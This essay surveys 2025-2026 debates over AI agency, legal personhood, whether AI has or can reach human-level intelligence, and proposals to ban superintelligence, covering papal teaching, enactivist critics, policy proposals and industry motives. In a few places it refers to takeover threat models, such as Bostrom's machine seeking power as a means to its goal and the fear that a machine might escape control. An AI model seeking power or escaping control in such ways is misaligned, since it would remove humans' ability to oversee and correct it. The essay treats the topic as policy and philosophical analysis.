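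Pope Leo XIV, who succeeded Francis in 2025, devoted his first encyclical to protecting the human person in the age of AI. The Vatican press office's announcement, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), notes that he signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the conditions of workers. According to Wikipedia's *Magnifica Humanitas*, he presented the text in person, which popes seldom do, and Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, attended. Olah's presence suggests that at least one AI company wanted to listen, whereas most of the critics have had less attention from the industry.

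### Rights for machines

On 30 October 2026 Leo XIV told a group of AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. Catholic World News reported that he also wanted decisions about life, freedom and the use of force to stay under human oversight. In his view, many of the right ethical principles are already known, but people lack institutions to put them into practice.

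Timaite and Castelle, two researchers at the University of Warwick, had reached a similar conclusion without theology. In *Agents without Agency*, they draw on sociology and anthropology to argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, and sometimes to machines, rather than a quantity inside a model. Those attributions depend on whom people are prepared to hold accountable. A company that persuades the public that its model is an agent can therefore shift blame onto the model. They suggest that regulators could treat agency as a kind of social licence, to be granted or withheld.

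If a port authority's planning system were a legal person, villagers who lost their homes to a new quay might have to sue the software, which may have no money and no fear of losing. This is a good reason to keep the port authority responsible, even if the system turned out to have a mind.

Timaite and Castelle go too far when they call talk of "increasing agency" nonsensical. Engineers can measure how long a system works without help and how many decisions it makes in that time. Both have increased, and both matter for safety whatever people call them. A law could hold companies fully responsible for their AI agents and require more safeguards for agents that work alone for a day than for those that stop every minute to ask.

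### "Never" and "already" in the same journal

Enactivists reached one of their largest audiences in January 2025, when *Nature* published the letter "Why AI will never be able to acquire human-level intelligence". Daily Philosophy's *The Myth of Thinking Machines* attributes it to Muñoz, Bernácer, Noë and Thompson. You On AI's online guide *Thompson's Nature Letter (2025)* lists different co-authors for Thompson, apparently by mistake. The Vatican expressed similar views in *Antiqua et Nova*, but the letter cannot have prompted them, because Francis approved the document on 14 January and its writers had begun work by the previous autumn.

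In a letter, Muñoz and colleagues argue that human intelligence has a biological foundation and that perception and thought depend on a living body, so language models, which have no body, will never achieve AGI. You On AI stresses that "never" is meant as a point about concepts, not engineering timetables. Read that way, a government cannot use the letter to decide what to prepare for. If human-level intelligence includes having a living body, no language model will ever have it, but a model may still do the work of a lawyer or a general.

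In Daily Philosophy, Luka Zurkic concluded from the letter and Noë's other essays that the fear of thinking machines is ungrounded because nobody can manufacture a replica of the human mind. Andreas Matthias replied on the same page that people also fear atomic bombs, which don't replicate a mind. He added that the machines that put weavers out of work only had to make cloth that was good enough. He also compared AI systems to the soldiers of an invading army, who act on orders and not from any need of their own. Barandiaran and Almendros would point out that soldiers do have needs and sometimes refuse orders. That difference strengthens Matthias's case, since he most fears a dictator with robots that never refuse.

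In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues, who argued that language models already have human-level intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises their reasoning that no single test is decisive for people or machines, but that evidence accumulates, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we have for the models. One critic objected that this treats people and models as similar black boxes, although engineers built the models and know the principle they work on. But the engineers who know how a network was trained are still trying to find out what it has learned.

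Within about a year, one journal published both the claim that AI would never reach human-level intelligence and the claim that it already had. The disagreement is mostly over what "intelligence" means. A list of tasks would have been more useful to a minister who wanted to know what AI systems would be able to do in five years.

Other critics have also reached beyond their own disciplines. *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, by the neuroscientist Anil Seth, won the 2025 Berggruen Prize for an English-language essay. Jaeger used a footnote to try to correct a claim that the US senator Chris Murphy had posted online. These examples suggest that the critics have an audience, but not yet that they have influenced what governments do.

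### Banning a machine that may be impossible

The strongest political proposals start from the opposite premise, that superintelligence is possible. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a ban on developing it until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. Reason magazine reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. Casar has since prioritised a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, the process at the centre of Good's argument.

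That November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing more advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites the warnings of the companies' own leaders.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a defence of Landgrebe and Smith's book published in October, calls the idea that people are building the tools of their own destruction an extreme hyperbole. Someone who agreed would see a ban on superintelligence as pointless but harmless, like a ban on perpetual motion machines. They would worry more about the bill's list of precursor traits, which could stop companies from building systems that are both possible and useful.

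People can support a ban for very different reasons. The signatories of the Statement include Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who has advised the Vatican on AI, alongside computer scientists who expect machines to surpass humans within years. James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks that talk of superintelligence mainly serves the companies building AI. Yet he suggests requiring developers to show that their systems are safe before release, and limiting the most dangerous research through international agreements. He wants such rules because he thinks the public, not a few companies, should decide how to use a powerful technology, whereas an alignment researcher wants them because a machine might escape control.

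This kind of agreement may not last once someone has to write a legal definition of intelligence. Suppose a law prohibited any AI system with "general intelligence and goals of its own". A company could call an enactivist as an expert witness, who would sincerely testify that no computer program has either. The law would then cover nothing. A definition based on performance, such as completing most professional tasks without supervision, would avoid that problem, and a judge could apply it without deciding whether machines have minds. Enactivists who want strict regulation therefore have a reason to prefer a legal definition of intelligence that they reject in philosophy.

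### Who gains from prophecy?

O'Sullivan set out his case in December 2025 in Noema's *The Politics of Superintelligence* (2025). The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The loudest prophets of superintelligence run the companies that are trying to build it.
2. Their warnings make them look like humanity's indispensable guardians, and help to justify enormous investments and little outside control.
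3. The warnings also draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as the constant monitoring of warehouse workers and the trauma of people paid to label violent material.
4. Calling superintelligence inevitable hides the fact that people are choosing to fund it.
5. The prophecy is therefore best understood as "a strategy for power".

O'Sullivan does not cite McLuhan, Heidegger or the enactivists, but he praises projects that treat intelligence as relational and embodied, such as data platforms run by Indigenous communities. His main complaint is a version of the wrong-aim claim. Ellul thought nobody directs technology as a whole, while O'Sullivan blames particular executives and investors for manufacturing its apparent inevitability. Both can be partly right, because executives exaggerate how little choice they have, but a company that stopped alone could still lose its customers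 to a rival.

His first step leaves out many of the people who give warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and the groups behind the California lawsuit want to stop the companies. If executives did mean their warnings to keep regulators away, they miscalculated, because their opponents are now using those warnings against them in court.

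Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the third step in 2025. In their experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, reading about existential risks from AI made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation and other present harms. They remained more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe. The experiments didn't measure how legislators spend their time or where research money goes, which are O'Sullivan's main concerns. His evidence that governments put future systems first includes President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Donald Trump had revoked eleven months before the essay appeared.

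The economist Carvalho (2025) similarly thinks fears of malicious superintelligence have overshadowed AI's political and economic risks, though he says in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that its effects could be unlike those of any earlier automation. Lindsay (2025), writing about security policy in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, is suspicious of the excitement about AGI, partly because people define the term in so many ways. His title suggests the same comparison with the last days that Hui makes at greater length.

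The artist and researcher Dejan Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, argues that research institutes on existential risk help the AI industry by spreading its speculations. He also says there is no reason to think a program with a fixed goal would make domination its ultimate purpose. Bostrom's argument does not depend on such a purpose, because his pi-calculating machine would seek power only as a way to calculate more digits.

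Even a good argument about the motives of people who warn about superintelligence would not change how dangerous it is. Fire-alarm sellers profit from the fear of fire, but fire is still dangerous. O'Sullivan more or less concedes this when he says that his proposals do not depend on whether superintelligence arrives.

### Who gains from doubt?

Sceptics are open to the same suspicion, as Baum foresaw in 2018. The clearest example is Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests heavily in AI. In a 2023 essay against regulation, he wrote that AI will not want to kill anyone "because it's not alive", and compared it to a toaster. His premise for this no-threat claim is almost the same as Jaeger's, but Andreessen used the claim to argue that companies should build AI as fast as they can, while Jaeger thinks regulation is urgent.

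Andreessen also accused some executives of exaggerating the danger to win rules that would keep out competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the same charge against Anthropic, saying it was using fear to capture its regulators. Two months later O'Sullivan dismissed the company's concern for safety as theatre. He and Sacks agree that the warnings are self-serving, but O'Sullivan wants more public control over AI companies and Sacks wanted less, so the argument that predictions of superintelligence benefit the powerful can also help powerful people who oppose such control.

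Some sceptics with ties to the industry are not defending it. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft, said in a November 2025 talk that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years as self-regulating collective systems. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) reports his view that separating AI from people makes it dangerous and unproductive. Stiegler would have agreed that intelligence was never only in individual heads. Weyl's definition is convenient for Microsoft, since nobody could ban a superintelligence that already includes every market and university. But his warning about separating AI from people counts against replacing employees with software, which many of Microsoft's customers hope to do.

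On 14 September 2026 Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported. There is no sign of a link between his remark and the critics, although the new defence of Landgrebe and Smith's book appeared within weeks of it. In his reported remarks that autumn, Trump talked about competition with China and the burden of regulation, and did not mention bodies, meaning or the mathematics of complex systems. By November he was willing to accept guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind. In the meantime he had set up an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, a name that suggests he did not think superintelligence was impossible.
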